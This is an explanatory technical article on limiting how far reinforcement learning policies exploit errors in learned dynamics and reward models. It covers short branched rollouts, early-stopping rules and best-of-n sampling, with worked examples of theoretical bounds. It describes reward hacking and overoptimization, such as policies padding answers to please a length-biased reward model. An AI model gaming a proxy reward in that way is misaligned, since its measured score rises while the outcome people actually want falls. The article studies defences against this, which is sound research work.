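# Short model rollouts and limited optimization steps as ways to bound exploitation

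## Learned models, learned rewards and three ways to limit optimization

Reinforcement learning trains a program using rewards. The program follows a policy, a rule that takes in the current state (such as a robot's joint angles and velocities, or the text written so far) and assigns a probability to each possible action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these rewards, called the return. Running the environment and obtaining rewards can both be slow or difficult. Actions on a real robot take time and wear it out, and no formula exists for the quality of a summary, so a person has to read and judge it.

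Designers often train a policy using a learned substitute for the environment or the true reward. A learned dynamics model is a neural network, fitted to recorded transitions, that predicts the next state and often the reward, so the policy can train on predicted trajectories. A reward model is a network, fitted to human preferences or labels, that scores a finished output. Either one supplies a proxy, an imperfect quantity that training maximizes in place of the true reward. The true reward is what the designer cares about, but it is seldom practical to measure during training.

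Every learned model or learned reward has errors, and a policy that trains on it for long enough tends to exploit them. Exploitation means that the policy's score rises because of the errors while its true reward stays the same or falls. Some remedies change the learned model or reward, for instance by collecting more varied data or by lowering its estimates wherever it is uncertain (pessimism). Others leave the errors in place and limit the optimizer.

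Many of these training methods also use a critic, a network that estimates the future return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s. The critic learns by bootstrapping, which means its training target for a transition includes its own estimate at the next state s′. The target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, a′ is the next action and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A single transition can therefore carry information about the distant future, but an error at s′ also passes into the estimate at s. When a learned dynamics model supplies r and s′, its errors enter the critic's estimates in the same way. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, contrasts planning, which uses predictions only to pick the next action, with training a policy on predictions, which carries their errors into the policy through value and policy updates.

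### A walking robot and a text summarizer

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports an unusually clear case of exploitation in rebuilt versions of a learned simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D, trained on 10,000 recorded rows of walking data. The rebuilt simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately. Policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes in a physics simulator. None of the 10,000 rows records a fall, so the network that predicts the end of an episode had no example to learn from, and nothing in training discouraged motions that would topple the robot. The imagined states and commands of the failed policies lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the policy published with the original simulator.

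*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes the same pattern in another legged robot. A dynamics model fitted to data from a single finished policy predicted steady walking for a candidate policy that collapsed immediately in a high-fidelity simulator. The authors addressed this by collecting data from more policies. The normalized return rose from 0.15 with one policy to 0.42 with 50, and reached 0.90 in their full configuration, which used 320.

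The standard early example for language models is summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) paid labelers to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model to predict their choices, and then trained a policy to raise the reward model's score. Labelers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But when the researchers kept optimizing against a fixed reward model, labelers' preference for the policy's summaries stopped improving and then fell.

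A typical error of such reward models is to overvalue length. If longer answers are better throughout the comparisons a reward model has learned from, it may reward length itself, and a policy can then raise its score by writing past the point where more words help. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this illustration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and add that they had seen optimized policies produce very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

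### Why the errors come out in the policy's favour

The robot and the summarizer fail for the same reason. A network fitted to data is accurate near that data, and the usual guarantees of supervised learning cover only new cases drawn from the same distribution. Optimization changes that distribution. According to *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018), policy training steers "exactly towards areas where data is scarce and the model is inaccurate". *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets, states that the further a policy departs from the one that collected the data, the further its states lie outside the data and the more likely the model is to err.

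That explains the size of the errors but not their direction. Far from the data, a network will score some bad actions too low and others too high. The underestimates do little damage here, because the policy learns to avoid those actions. But it learns to choose the actions that are scored too high. Even if the errors average out to zero over all actions, the ones that remain in the policy's behaviour after training are mostly overestimates.

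*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation and reward hacking by the same condition. A learned dynamics model is exploitable if one policy has a higher expected return than another in the real environment but a lower one in the model. Reward hacking is the same except that the reward function is wrong instead of the dynamics. Both are inversions, in which the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The paper proves, for finite sets of states and actions, that an inversion exists whenever the set of available policies is rich enough to allow small adjustments in every direction and the two returns neither rank all policies identically nor treat them all as equal. The theorem also holds for nearly optimal policies, so considering only those does not rule out inversions.

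Any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by keeping the true dynamics and choosing a wrong reward that produces the same inversion in the ranking of policies. But reward hacking can't always be turned into model exploitation. If the reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, errors about the next state cannot change the ranking, while a wrong reward still can.

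The theorem is discouraging for designers, but it proves only that a wrongly ranked pair exists, not how bad the misranking is or whether a given training run will reach it. A designer who limits optimization is betting that the run will stop before reaching such a pair.

Limiting optimization looks reasonable because the damage usually comes late. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the learned score, while the true reward rises at first and then often declines. Overoptimization is the part of training after that peak. It also happens with learned dynamics models. When Kurutach and colleagues trained a simulated swimming robot on a single learned model, the predicted return had risen by the end of each round of policy training, while the real return had fallen. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement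 Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes overoptimization, in which training relies too heavily on an outside signal, from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its own training data too narrowly.

Random noise in the proxy would not by itself produce the decline. Gao and colleagues analyze a toy case in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy then raises true reward and noise in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of each gain in the proxy is a gain in true reward, so the true reward lags behind the proxy but keeps rising. For it to fall, its relation to the proxy has to change during optimization, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in their own experiments to outputs drifting away from the reward model's training data. If that is right, an optimizer that stays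 close to the data should get most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm. But the proxy cannot be used to detect when the true reward peaks, because it keeps rising past that point.

### The three limits

The first limit applies to learned dynamics models. To simulate a long trajectory, the model has to use each prediction as the input for the next, so small mistakes accumulate and the trajectory drifts further from reality. This is called compounding error. A branched rollout limits it by starting from a state visited in the real environment, simulating *k* steps with the current policy, and then starting again from another real state. The rollout length *k* can be as low as one. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) built model-based policy optimization (MBPO) around branched rollouts and proved bounds on the gap between simulated and real return. Their benchmark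 tasks lasted 1,000 steps, but rollouts of a few steps were usable because of bootstrapping, in which the critic estimates the return beyond the end of the rollout.

Early stopping limits the number of training steps, either through a fixed cap or a criterion measured during training. Kurutach and colleagues trained several dynamics models on the same data and checked the policy after every five updates. They continued training while the policy was improving in more than 70% of the models, with a small allowance for temporary setbacks. They found early stopping with a single model insufficient, because the policy was trained and evaluated on the same model, so the same errors affected both.

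In best-of-*n* sampling, the reference policy, where optimization starts, generates *n* outputs, the reward model scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. This does not train the policy. With *n* = 1 the reward model has no influence, and each further sample gives it another output to select from.

Comparing these limits requires a measure of policy shift, the distance between the current policy and the reference policy. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. It runs from 0, for identical policies, to 1, for policies that never choose the same action. If the reference policy chooses left or right with equal probability and the trained policy goes left 80% of the time, the total variation distance is 0.3.

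The density ratio is how many times more likely an output is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the trained policy's outputs. In the left-right example, it is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). KL divergence has no upper limit, and it becomes large when the trained policy often produces outputs that the reference policy almost never produces. Total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality). In the example, this bound is 0.31, just above the true value of 0.3.

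For best-of-*n*, Gao and colleagues compute the KL divergence from *n* alone, as ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. A thousand samples give about 5.9 nats and 60,000 give about 10, and doubling *n* never adds more than 0.7. In their reinforcement learning runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when nothing constrained it, so doubling the steps roughly quadrupled it. They warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, because reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimization. A small, well-aimed change to a policy can also alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

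| Limit | Setting | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short branched rollouts | Rollout length *k* | Consecutive queries to the learned dynamics model | The number of rollouts and policy updates, and how far the policy moves |
| Step cap or early stopping | Number of training steps | Distance travelled from the reference policy, for a given step size | The direction of travel, and the distance if the step size changes |
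| Small best-of-*n* | Number of samples *n* | Selection among outputs the reference policy already produces | Errors of the reward model on those outputs |

A cap on the number of steps means little unless the optimizer is also specified, because a hundred small updates and a hundred large ones can produce very different policies. Kurutach and colleagues used an update rule with its own KL setting for each step. Another way to limit the policy's movement is to penalize its distance from the original policy directly. Stiennon and colleagues did this by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the log density ratio between the trained policy and the original one, partly to keep the summaries close to those the reward model was trained on.

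### Depth of query and strength of optimization

Short rollouts limit how far the policy's training reaches into the learned model but, unlike the other two limits, not how hard the policy is then optimized on the result. Janner and colleagues note that earlier methods with guarantees kept the policy near a reference, "whereas we do not constrain the policy". In practice, a small *k* went together with more optimization. Because short rollouts take little compute and start from many different real states, MBPO could generate many simulated transitions and take 20 to 40 policy updates for each real step, more than is typically stable without a model.

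A policy can exploit a learned model's errors even when rollouts are one step long (*k* = 1). The model predicts a next state and a reward for whatever action the policy picks, and with enough updates the policy can settle on the action with the most favorable prediction. Reward models are a clearer example, because they score a whole summary in a single query. There is no chain of predictions to shorten, yet overoptimization happens anyway. Short rollouts can still work in practice, and Janner and colleagues found that returns under the model and in the environment agreed closely on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. But when a policy trained on short rollouts doesn't exploit the model, the rollout length can only be part of the reason.

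Recent work on robots treats compounding error and policy shift separately. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, train policies that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements, using a video-generating network as the simulator. They limit compounding error by starting short rollouts from recorded states at the beginning of each stage of a task. Their full method, which includes more than short rollouts, raised success on a four-stage phone-packaging task from 30% to 75%. The framework they build on, *WoVR* (2026), handles policy shift with a second component. As the policy changes, its actions drift away from those the simulator was trained on, so after a phase of training the researchers run the new policy on the real task to collect fresh trajectories and retrain the simulator. This step would be unnecessary if a small *k* were enough to handle policy shift.

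A step cap and a small *n* limit the optimization itself, whatever the learned object is. That makes them the more direct protection, but someone still has to choose both numbers, usually by trying several values with one model and one optimizer. Does any of the three limits guarantee anything about the true reward, and does that guarantee still hold for a stronger optimizer under the same limit?

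## Theory: what the bounds for short rollouts prove

Janner and colleagues proved three theorems about model-based policy optimization. Each limits how far a policy's real return can fall below its simulated return, in the form

η[π] ≥ η̂[π] − C

where η[π] is the return of policy π in the real environment, η̂[π] is its return in the learned dynamics model, and C is a penalty calculated from the errors involved. If training raises the simulated return by more than C, the real return must rise too. The value of such a guarantee depends on how large C is.

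The penalties use three measures of error:

- Model error, ε_m, is the total variation distance between the model's prediction of the next state and reward and the real distribution. It is an average over the states that the data-collecting policy π_D visits at a given time step, taken at the worst time step. The model's loss on held-out data gives an estimate of it.
- Policy shift, ε_π, is the total variation distance between π and π_D in the state where they differ most.
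- Model error under the new policy, ε_m′, is the same as ε_m except that the average runs over the states that π visits. (The main text of the paper writes π_D here, but the appendix and the discussion around the theorem show that π is meant.)

The paper has no worked example, so the numbers below come from putting round values into its formulas. Let γ be 0.99 and let every reward lie between 0 and 1, so the largest reward, r_max, is 1 and returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Let ε_m and ε_π both be 0.01, which is very small. For example, a policy shifts by 0.01 if it goes from choosing left 50% of the time to choosing left 51% of the time.

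### Full rollouts

Theorem 4.1 applies when the policy trains on complete simulated trajectories. Its penalty is

C = 2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π/(1 − γ)

The squared term comes from compounding error. If two processes differ by at most δ at every step, the distributions of states they reach differ by at most tδ after *t* steps. Adding up the effect on discounted rewards over all steps gives a total proportional to γδ/(1 − γ)². Policy shift counts twice because the model's error is known only on the states of π_D, so the proof uses π_D as an intermediate comparison. It first compares π with π_D in the real environment, where they differ by at most ε_π per step. It then compares π_D in the real environment with π in the model, which differ by at most ε_m + ε_π per step.

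In the example, the two terms are 594 and 4, so the penalty is 598. A policy with a perfect simulated return of 100 is therefore guaranteed a real return of at least −498, which is uninformative when rewards can't be negative. The bound is this loose because the distance it assumes between the state distributions grows without limit, although the true distance can't exceed 1. At 0.03 per step, the assumed distance passes 1 after 34 steps, when 71% of the discounted reward is still to come. For the penalty to drop below 100, ε_m and ε_π would both have to be under about 0.0017. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that when the model's error is high, there may be no policy that improves enough to satisfy the condition.

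### Branched rollouts

Theorem 4.2 replaces the simulated return with the return estimated from branched rollouts. The state at a given time now comes from running π_D in the real environment and then π in the model for the last *k* steps. The penalty becomes

2r_max × [γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)]

The terms containing γ^k account for the error from starting in states that the old policy reached, and they shrink as the rollout gets longer. The last term accounts for the error from taking *k* steps in an imperfect model, and it grows with *k*. The two never balance, although *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) presents the theorem as formalizing a trade-off between them.

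The terms containing γ^k add up to γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ)². Lengthening the rollout from *k* to *k* + 1 lowers this sum by γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) and raises the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). The decrease is largest for the first model step, where it equals ε_π/(1 − γ), and even there it is at most half the increase. In the example, the first step lowers the sum inside the bracket by 1 and raises it by 3, so the penalty rises from 204 at *k* = 0 to 208 at *k* = 1. Other values of ε_m, ε_π and γ change these amounts, but a longer rollout always raises the penalty. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that the bound, taken literally, is best at *k* = 0, "corresponding to not using the model at all".

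Theorem 4.2 therefore gives a better bound for short rollouts than for long ones, but by the same reasoning the bound is best with no rollouts, so it can't justify using a learned model for short rollouts.

### Using the error under the new policy

Janner and colleagues blame the expression ε_m + 2ε_π, which uses a worst-case estimate of how quickly the model loses accuracy as the policy changes. To measure the rate in practice, they trained a model on data from one policy, continued to optimize the policy without retraining the model, and recorded the model's loss on each later policy. The loss rose with the KL divergence from the original policy, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

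Theorem 4.3 uses the error under the new policy directly. After the same simplification as before, its penalty is

2r_max × [γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k ε_m′/(1 − γ)]

An extra model step now lowers the penalty as long as γ^k ε_π is greater than ε_m′. The best rollout length is the smallest *k* for which γ^k ε_π ≤ ε_m′. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.01, the penalty without any model steps is 200, and the formula gives these values:

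| Error under the new policy, ε_m′ | Best *k* | Penalty at the best *k* | Penalty at *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 230 | 66 | 198 |
| 0.005 | 69 | 169 | 199 |
| 0.009 | 11 | 199 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 200 | 202 |

This theorem can justify using the model only when ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π. If the model's error on its own training distribution is 0.01, as in the earlier example, meeting this condition would require the model to be more accurate on the new policy's states than on the states it was trained on. The first three rows of the table are based on a better model than the one in that example.

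The best *k* is often much longer than what people usually mean by a short rollout, for example 69 or 230 steps. The penalty at *k* = 1 is almost the same as the penalty without a model. Rawat reads Theorem 4.3 as "justifying short rollouts as the right way to spend a fixed model-error budget". A more exact reading is that the theorem justifies a rollout length anywhere from zero to several hundred steps, depending on the ratio of ε_m′ to ε_π.

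In three of the four rows, the penalty is also larger than any possible return. In those cases the bound can rank rollout lengths, but it guarantees nothing about the real return of the resulting policy. Guaranteeing that the real return is within 10 points of the simulated one, with ε_m′ at half of ε_π, would require a policy shift below 0.0006. A policy that went left 50% of the time could then go left at most 50.06% of the time.

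The best rollout length *k* also changes during training. Janner and colleagues approximate ε_m′ as ε_m plus a slope times ε_π, and estimate the slope from measurements like those above. If ε_m is 0.002, ε_π is 0.01 and the slope is 0.3, then ε_m′ is 0.005 and the best *k* is 69. If the policy shift ε_π doubles to 0.02, ε_m′ rises to 0.008, the best *k* rises to 92 and the penalty rises from 169 to 306. If ε_π stays at 0.01 but the model has less data and the slope is 0.8, the best *k* is 0.

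A larger policy shift calls for a longer rollout because branched rollouts start in states the old policy reached, and following the new policy for more steps brings the simulated states closer to those the new policy would visit. In Theorem 4.3, the model helps by correcting for out-of-date data, not by preventing exploitation.

### What MBPO leaves uncontrolled

All three bounds require a small policy shift. In the theoretical version of the algorithm, the optimizer maximizes the simulated return minus the penalty C, which grows as the policy moves away from π_D. The practical version drops the penalty and takes a fixed number of policy updates. It also starts its rollouts from states drawn uniformly from all the real data collected so far, so π_D is in effect a mixture of earlier policies, some of them old.

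ε_π is measured in the worst state, so a single state where the new policy never chooses what the old ones chose is enough to raise it to 1. The penalty in Theorem 4.3 is then 1,116, even with an ε_m′ of 0.01 and the best rollout length, 459 steps. Nobody would run rollouts that long, and the example only shows how little the choice of *k* can reduce the penalty once the policy has changed a lot.

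The error under the new policy, ε_m′, is also hard to obtain. Janner and colleagues note in their appendix that the bound is difficult to apply because supervised learning controls the model's error only on data from the previous policy. Measuring ε_m′ requires fresh data from the new policy in the real environment, and a designer with enough of that data can calculate the policy's real return directly, without a bound. A measurement from earlier in training can't be reused, since ε_m′ changes with every policy update and every time the model is retrained. It is also a single number for all states, and MBPO accordingly runs its rollouts to a fixed length "irrespective of model uncertainty", as *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out.

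A more basic problem is that the theorems measure model error by total variation. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, observe that MuJoCo, the physics simulator in which Janner and colleagues tested MBPO, is deterministic, so each state and action leads to exactly one next state. Total variation depends only on how much two distributions overlap, so a prediction that misses the true next state is at distance 1 from it whether it misses by a millimetre or a kilometre. If ε_m′ is 1, the best *k* in Theorem 4.3 is always 0, because ε_π can't be greater than 1. The theorem therefore can't explain why MBPO did well in these environments.

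### Tighter bounds and shortsighted policies

Fan and Ramadge fix this by using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A prediction close to the true next state then counts as a small error. Their proof assumes that one step multiplies a small difference between two states by at most *g*, and that γ*g* is less than 1. The calculation that yields the distribution of visited states is then a contraction, meaning that each repetition brings any two candidate distributions closer together. A small model error therefore produces only a limited error in the return.

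With γ = 0.99, *g* must be below about 1.01, so differences can grow by at most about 1% per step. Branched rollouts relax this condition. Fan and Ramadge describe them with a second, smaller discount factor β instead of a fixed *k*, which gives an expected rollout length of 1/(1 − β). The condition then becomes β*g* < 1. At β = 0.9, where the expected length is 10 steps, *g* can be as high as 1.11. This is an argument for short rollouts in systems where small errors grow quickly, such as a robot close to losing its balance.

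When the condition fails, the bound for full rollouts holds in one direction only. It guarantees that a policy that does well in the real environment will also do well in the model. It doesn't rule out the case designers most need to exclude, which is exploitation, where a policy does well in the model but badly in the real environment.

For environments with random transitions, Fan and Ramadge also tighten the earlier bounds by replacing some worst-case errors with averages. With every error set to 0.01, their formula for full rollouts gives a penalty of 299, half that of Theorem 4.1. Branched rollouts with β = 0.9 reduce the contribution of model error from 99 to 9. But the total is still 129, and 99 of that comes from a policy-shift term that doesn't contain β, so changing the rollout length can't reduce it.

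Fan and Ramadge's bound always gets smaller as rollouts get shorter, but they warn against concluding that β should be 0. At β = 0, where the bound is tightest, a rollout consists of a single recorded state, and the policy learns to maximize its immediate reward with no regard for what follows. The usual reward in MuJoCo's locomotion tasks is the robot's speed minus the squared size of its action. The speed is already part of the state, so the policy maximizes its immediate reward by applying no force, and the robot doesn't learn to walk.

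A sensible rollout length therefore has to balance the error against how much the policy can improve within the rollout, but the bound covers only the error. Fan and Ramadge suggest a β of about 0.9, but they base this on the rollout lengths that Janner and colleagues had found to work rather than deriving it from the theory.

The critic protects MBPO from this kind of shortsightedness even at *k* = 1, but it also has errors. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves that looking *H* steps ahead in a learned model multiplies the influence of those errors by at most γ^(H−1), but adds the model's errors. With γ = 0.99, the guaranteed reduction is only about 9% for ten steps and reaches 50% at 70 steps.

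### A shorter planning horizon as a limit on overfitting

The theorems so far bound the damage for a policy at a given distance from the data, regardless of how the optimizer found it. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) examines how the policy is selected. A planner searches for the policy that scores best in a learned model, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one scores well because of the model's errors. The paper shows that lowering the discount factor reduces the number of candidates.

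The analysis uses two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, is part of the task and determines how good a policy really is. The planner uses its own discount factor, γ, which can be lower, and finds the policy that is exactly optimal in the learned model under γ, without early stopping or any other restraint on the search.

Jiang and colleagues count the candidate policies by fixing the reward function and including every policy that would be optimal under some possible set of transition probabilities. When γ is 0, only immediate rewards matter, so the set contains one policy, leaving aside ties. As γ rises, policies enter the set and none leave. To prove that none leave, they take a policy that is optimal at a low γ and change the environment so that every step has a fixed probability of staying in the same state. This delay exactly offsets the greater weight that a higher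 γ gives to future rewards, so the same policy is optimal there too. If some states offer higher rewards than others, then for γ close to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With 10 states and 2 actions, the count rises from 1 to at least 256 out of 1,024.

This count enters a bound on the planning loss, which is the difference in real value between the best possible policy and the planner's policy, in the state where that difference is largest. If the designer has *n* samples of the next state for each pair of state and action, then with probability at least 1 − δ the planning loss is no more than

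(γ_eval − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R_max/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n)

where R_max is the largest reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies at γ. The first term is the price of shortsightedness, and it disappears when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the price of trusting an inaccurate model. It grows with γ, both through the count of policies and through the factor 1/(1 − γ)², and shrinks as *n* increases. In general some intermediate γ is best, and more data moves it upward. This bound assumes that the rewards are known, and a second version in the paper covers rewards that are also estimated from data.

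This bound is no stronger a guarantee than the others. With γ_eval = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy can lose more than 100, yet at γ = 0.5 the first term alone is 98, regardless of the amount of data. The measured losses in the paper's experiments were only a few points. The bound is useful for predicting which way the best setting moves, and the experiments confirmed that direction.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions and built models from 5 to 50 short trajectories. Although γ_eval was 0.99, the planner's best discount factor was on average between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the number of trajectories. They also tested UCT, which plans by sampling a tree of possible futures from the current state, and found that the best planning depth increased as the number of sampled trajectories went from 5,000 to 100,000. *POMRL* (2022) reports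 that the best horizon also lengthens when the model improves because the learner starts with partly correct knowledge of the environment.

This result doesn't carry over to short branched rollouts when there is a critic. MBPO trains on one-step model transitions "as if they were obtained from the real environment" (*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, 2025), and the critic links them together using the task's own discount factor. The policy still maximizes a long-run return made up partly of model predictions, and no candidate policy has been ruled out. Reducing γ limits which policies the optimizer can select, but reducing the rollout length *k* while keeping γ at 0.99 only changes which states the model makes predictions for.

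Reducing γ shortens the planning horizon, which can cause a loss even when the model is accurate. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari find that this loss depends on properties of the environment, some concerning only the rewards and others only the transitions. A designer who doesn't know these properties can't calculate the loss from a given γ.

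No single value of γ works for every amount of data. When Jiang and colleagues compared fixed values of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99, the low values did relatively badly with plenty of data, and the high values did relatively badly with little. Choosing γ by cross-validation came close to the best fixed value at every sample size. The procedure divides the data into three parts, plans with a model built from two of them, and evaluates the resulting policy in a model built from the third. It can also mislead, because a model built from very little data is less random than the real environment and may make a shortsighted policy look better than it is.

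## Theory: when to stop training on a proxy reward

Limiting rollout length does not determine how long to train the policy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a rule for stopping training on a proxy reward before the true reward can fall. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and the paper uses the name for overoptimization. The derivation assumes a finite number of states and actions and an accurate model of the environment, so only the reward is wrong.

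### Policies as points in a polytope

The argument represents each policy by its occupancy measure, a list with one number for every pair of state and action. The number is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with a visit *t* steps in the future counting only γ^t:

ρ_π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The expected return is the sum of each entry of the occupancy measure times the reward for that state-action pair, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. Its dependence on the policy's action probabilities is more complicated, because early actions change which states come later. Finding the best policy therefore becomes a linear programming problem. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that one can first find the best occupancy measure and then recover the policy by dividing each entry by the total for its state.

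The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces like a cube, but usually in many more dimensions. Its corners are the occupancy measures of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions.

A reward function is also a list with one number per pair, so it defines a direction in the same space. Part of that list may not affect how policies rank. For example, adding 1 to every reward raises every policy's return by the same amount. Projecting the reward onto the dimensions of the polytope removes this part and leaves a vector pointing in the direction in which the return rises fastest. The angle θ between the projected true reward and the projected proxy is 0° exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

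In a small example that is not from the paper, a program has to give a concise answer, a padded one or a wrong one. Their true rewards are 5, 4 and 0, but the proxy overvalues length and scores them 4, 5 and 0. The program makes only one decision, so the occupancy measure is the three probabilities, and the polytope is a triangle with one answer at each corner. Both rewards average 3, and subtracting this average projects the true reward to (2, 1, −3) and the proxy to (1, 2, −3). Each vector has a length of about 3.74, and the angle between them is 21.8°.

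### Why the true reward rises and then may fall

Suppose training starts from a policy that chooses at random and follows steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to follow a path roughly similar to that of this idealized procedure. The starting point is inside the polytope, so at first the path is unrestricted and runs straight in the direction of the proxy. As long as θ is below 90°, this also raises the true return.

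Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action in some state has dropped to zero. That probability can't drop further, so the path turns and continues along the face in the direction that raises the proxy most. This direction can lower the true return.

In the example, the path has two segments:

| Point on the path | Concise | Padded | Wrong | Proxy return | True return |
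|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Where the path turns | 44% | 56% | 0% | 4.56 | 4.44 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5.00 | 4.00 |

The proxy and the true reward both score the wrong answer low, so both returns rise while its probability falls. After that, only the padded and concise answers are left, and the proxy ranks them in the wrong order.

After a turn, the true return can fall only if θ is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the face, which is 10.9° in the example. With more states and actions, the path meets many faces and turns at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent, the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. Later segments therefore point further away from the proxy, which makes a fall in the true return more likely. This is their explanation for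 why the damage tends to come late in training.

### The stopping rule

Theorem 1 in the paper compares any two policies, A and B. Write J₁ for the proxy return, ‖ρ_B − ρ_A‖ for the ordinary straight-line distance between the two occupancy measures, and ‖MR₁‖ for the length of the projected proxy. There is a reward function within angle θ of the proxy under which A is better than B if and only if

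(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖ρ_B − ρ_A‖ < sin(θ) × ‖MR₁‖

Moving from A to B lowers the true return if the direction of movement is more than 90° from the true reward. If that direction is at an angle φ to the proxy, it is at most φ + θ from the true reward, because the true reward is at most θ from the proxy. A fall is therefore possible only when φ is greater than 90° − θ, or equivalently when cos φ is less than sin θ. Since the proxy gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of the projected proxy, a fall is possible only when that gain is less than sin θ times the same length.

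Corollary 1 turns this into a stopping rule. During training, compare each policy with the next one, and stop at the first policy for which the next step's proxy gain per unit of distance is below sin(θ) × ‖MR₁‖. No step before that point can have lowered the true return, whichever reward within θ of the proxy is the true one. If the gain per unit of distance keeps decreasing, as it does in steepest ascent, each later step would lower the return for at least one possible true reward. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round. Followed literally, it would end training before the first step.)

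For example, suppose the projected proxy has length 1 and three successive segments of the path gain 1.0, 0.6 and 0.3 in proxy reward per unit of distance. If the designer is sure that θ is at most 30°, the threshold is 0.5, so training can complete the first two segments but not the third. If θ is at most 10°, the threshold is 0.17 and training can complete all three.

In the three-answer example, the threshold is 1.39. The first segment gains 3.74 per unit of distance and the second only 0.71, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the true return peaks at 4.44.

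### What happens when the optimizer changes

The stopping rule doesn't depend on the number of updates, so a faster optimizer on the same path stops at the same point after fewer updates. If each update in the example moves the policy by 0.01, it takes about 42 updates to reach the turn, and a designer might cap training at 42. With a new optimizer that moves the policy by 0.02 per update, the same cap would let the policy train well past the turn, and the true return would drop to 4.14. The stopping rule would end this second run after about 21 updates without retuning.

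This works only if the designer checks the policy often enough, because the theorem compares two policies and does not cover what happens between them. An optimizer that went from the starting policy to the padded answer in one update would gain 2.45 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, so the rule would allow the update. The true return would rise from 3 to 4, as guaranteed, but the run would have skipped the peak of 4.44.

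The guarantee holds even if a different optimizer takes a different path, because Theorem 1 applies to any pair of policies. If the gain per unit of distance doesn't decrease steadily, the rule may stop training too early, but it still prevents a fall.

The rule does need a correct upper bound on θ. Training stops earlier than necessary if the bound is too high. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if it is too low, the result may be as bad as with no stopping rule. If the designer in the example assumed that θ was at most 10°, the threshold would be 0.65. The second segment gains 0.71, so training would continue to the end and the true return would fall to 4.

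The angle θ depends on the true reward, the proxy and the environment, so a new reward model needs a new bound. The same two rewards can also have a different angle in another environment, because the projection depends on the environment's dynamics and the discount factor. Changing only the optimizer does not require retuning.

### Experiments and the cost of stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in environments small enough to solve with a table of values. These were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff the agent could slip off, randomly generated environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions and took one as the true reward. They mixed the two in different proportions to create ten proxies, some close to the true reward and others far.

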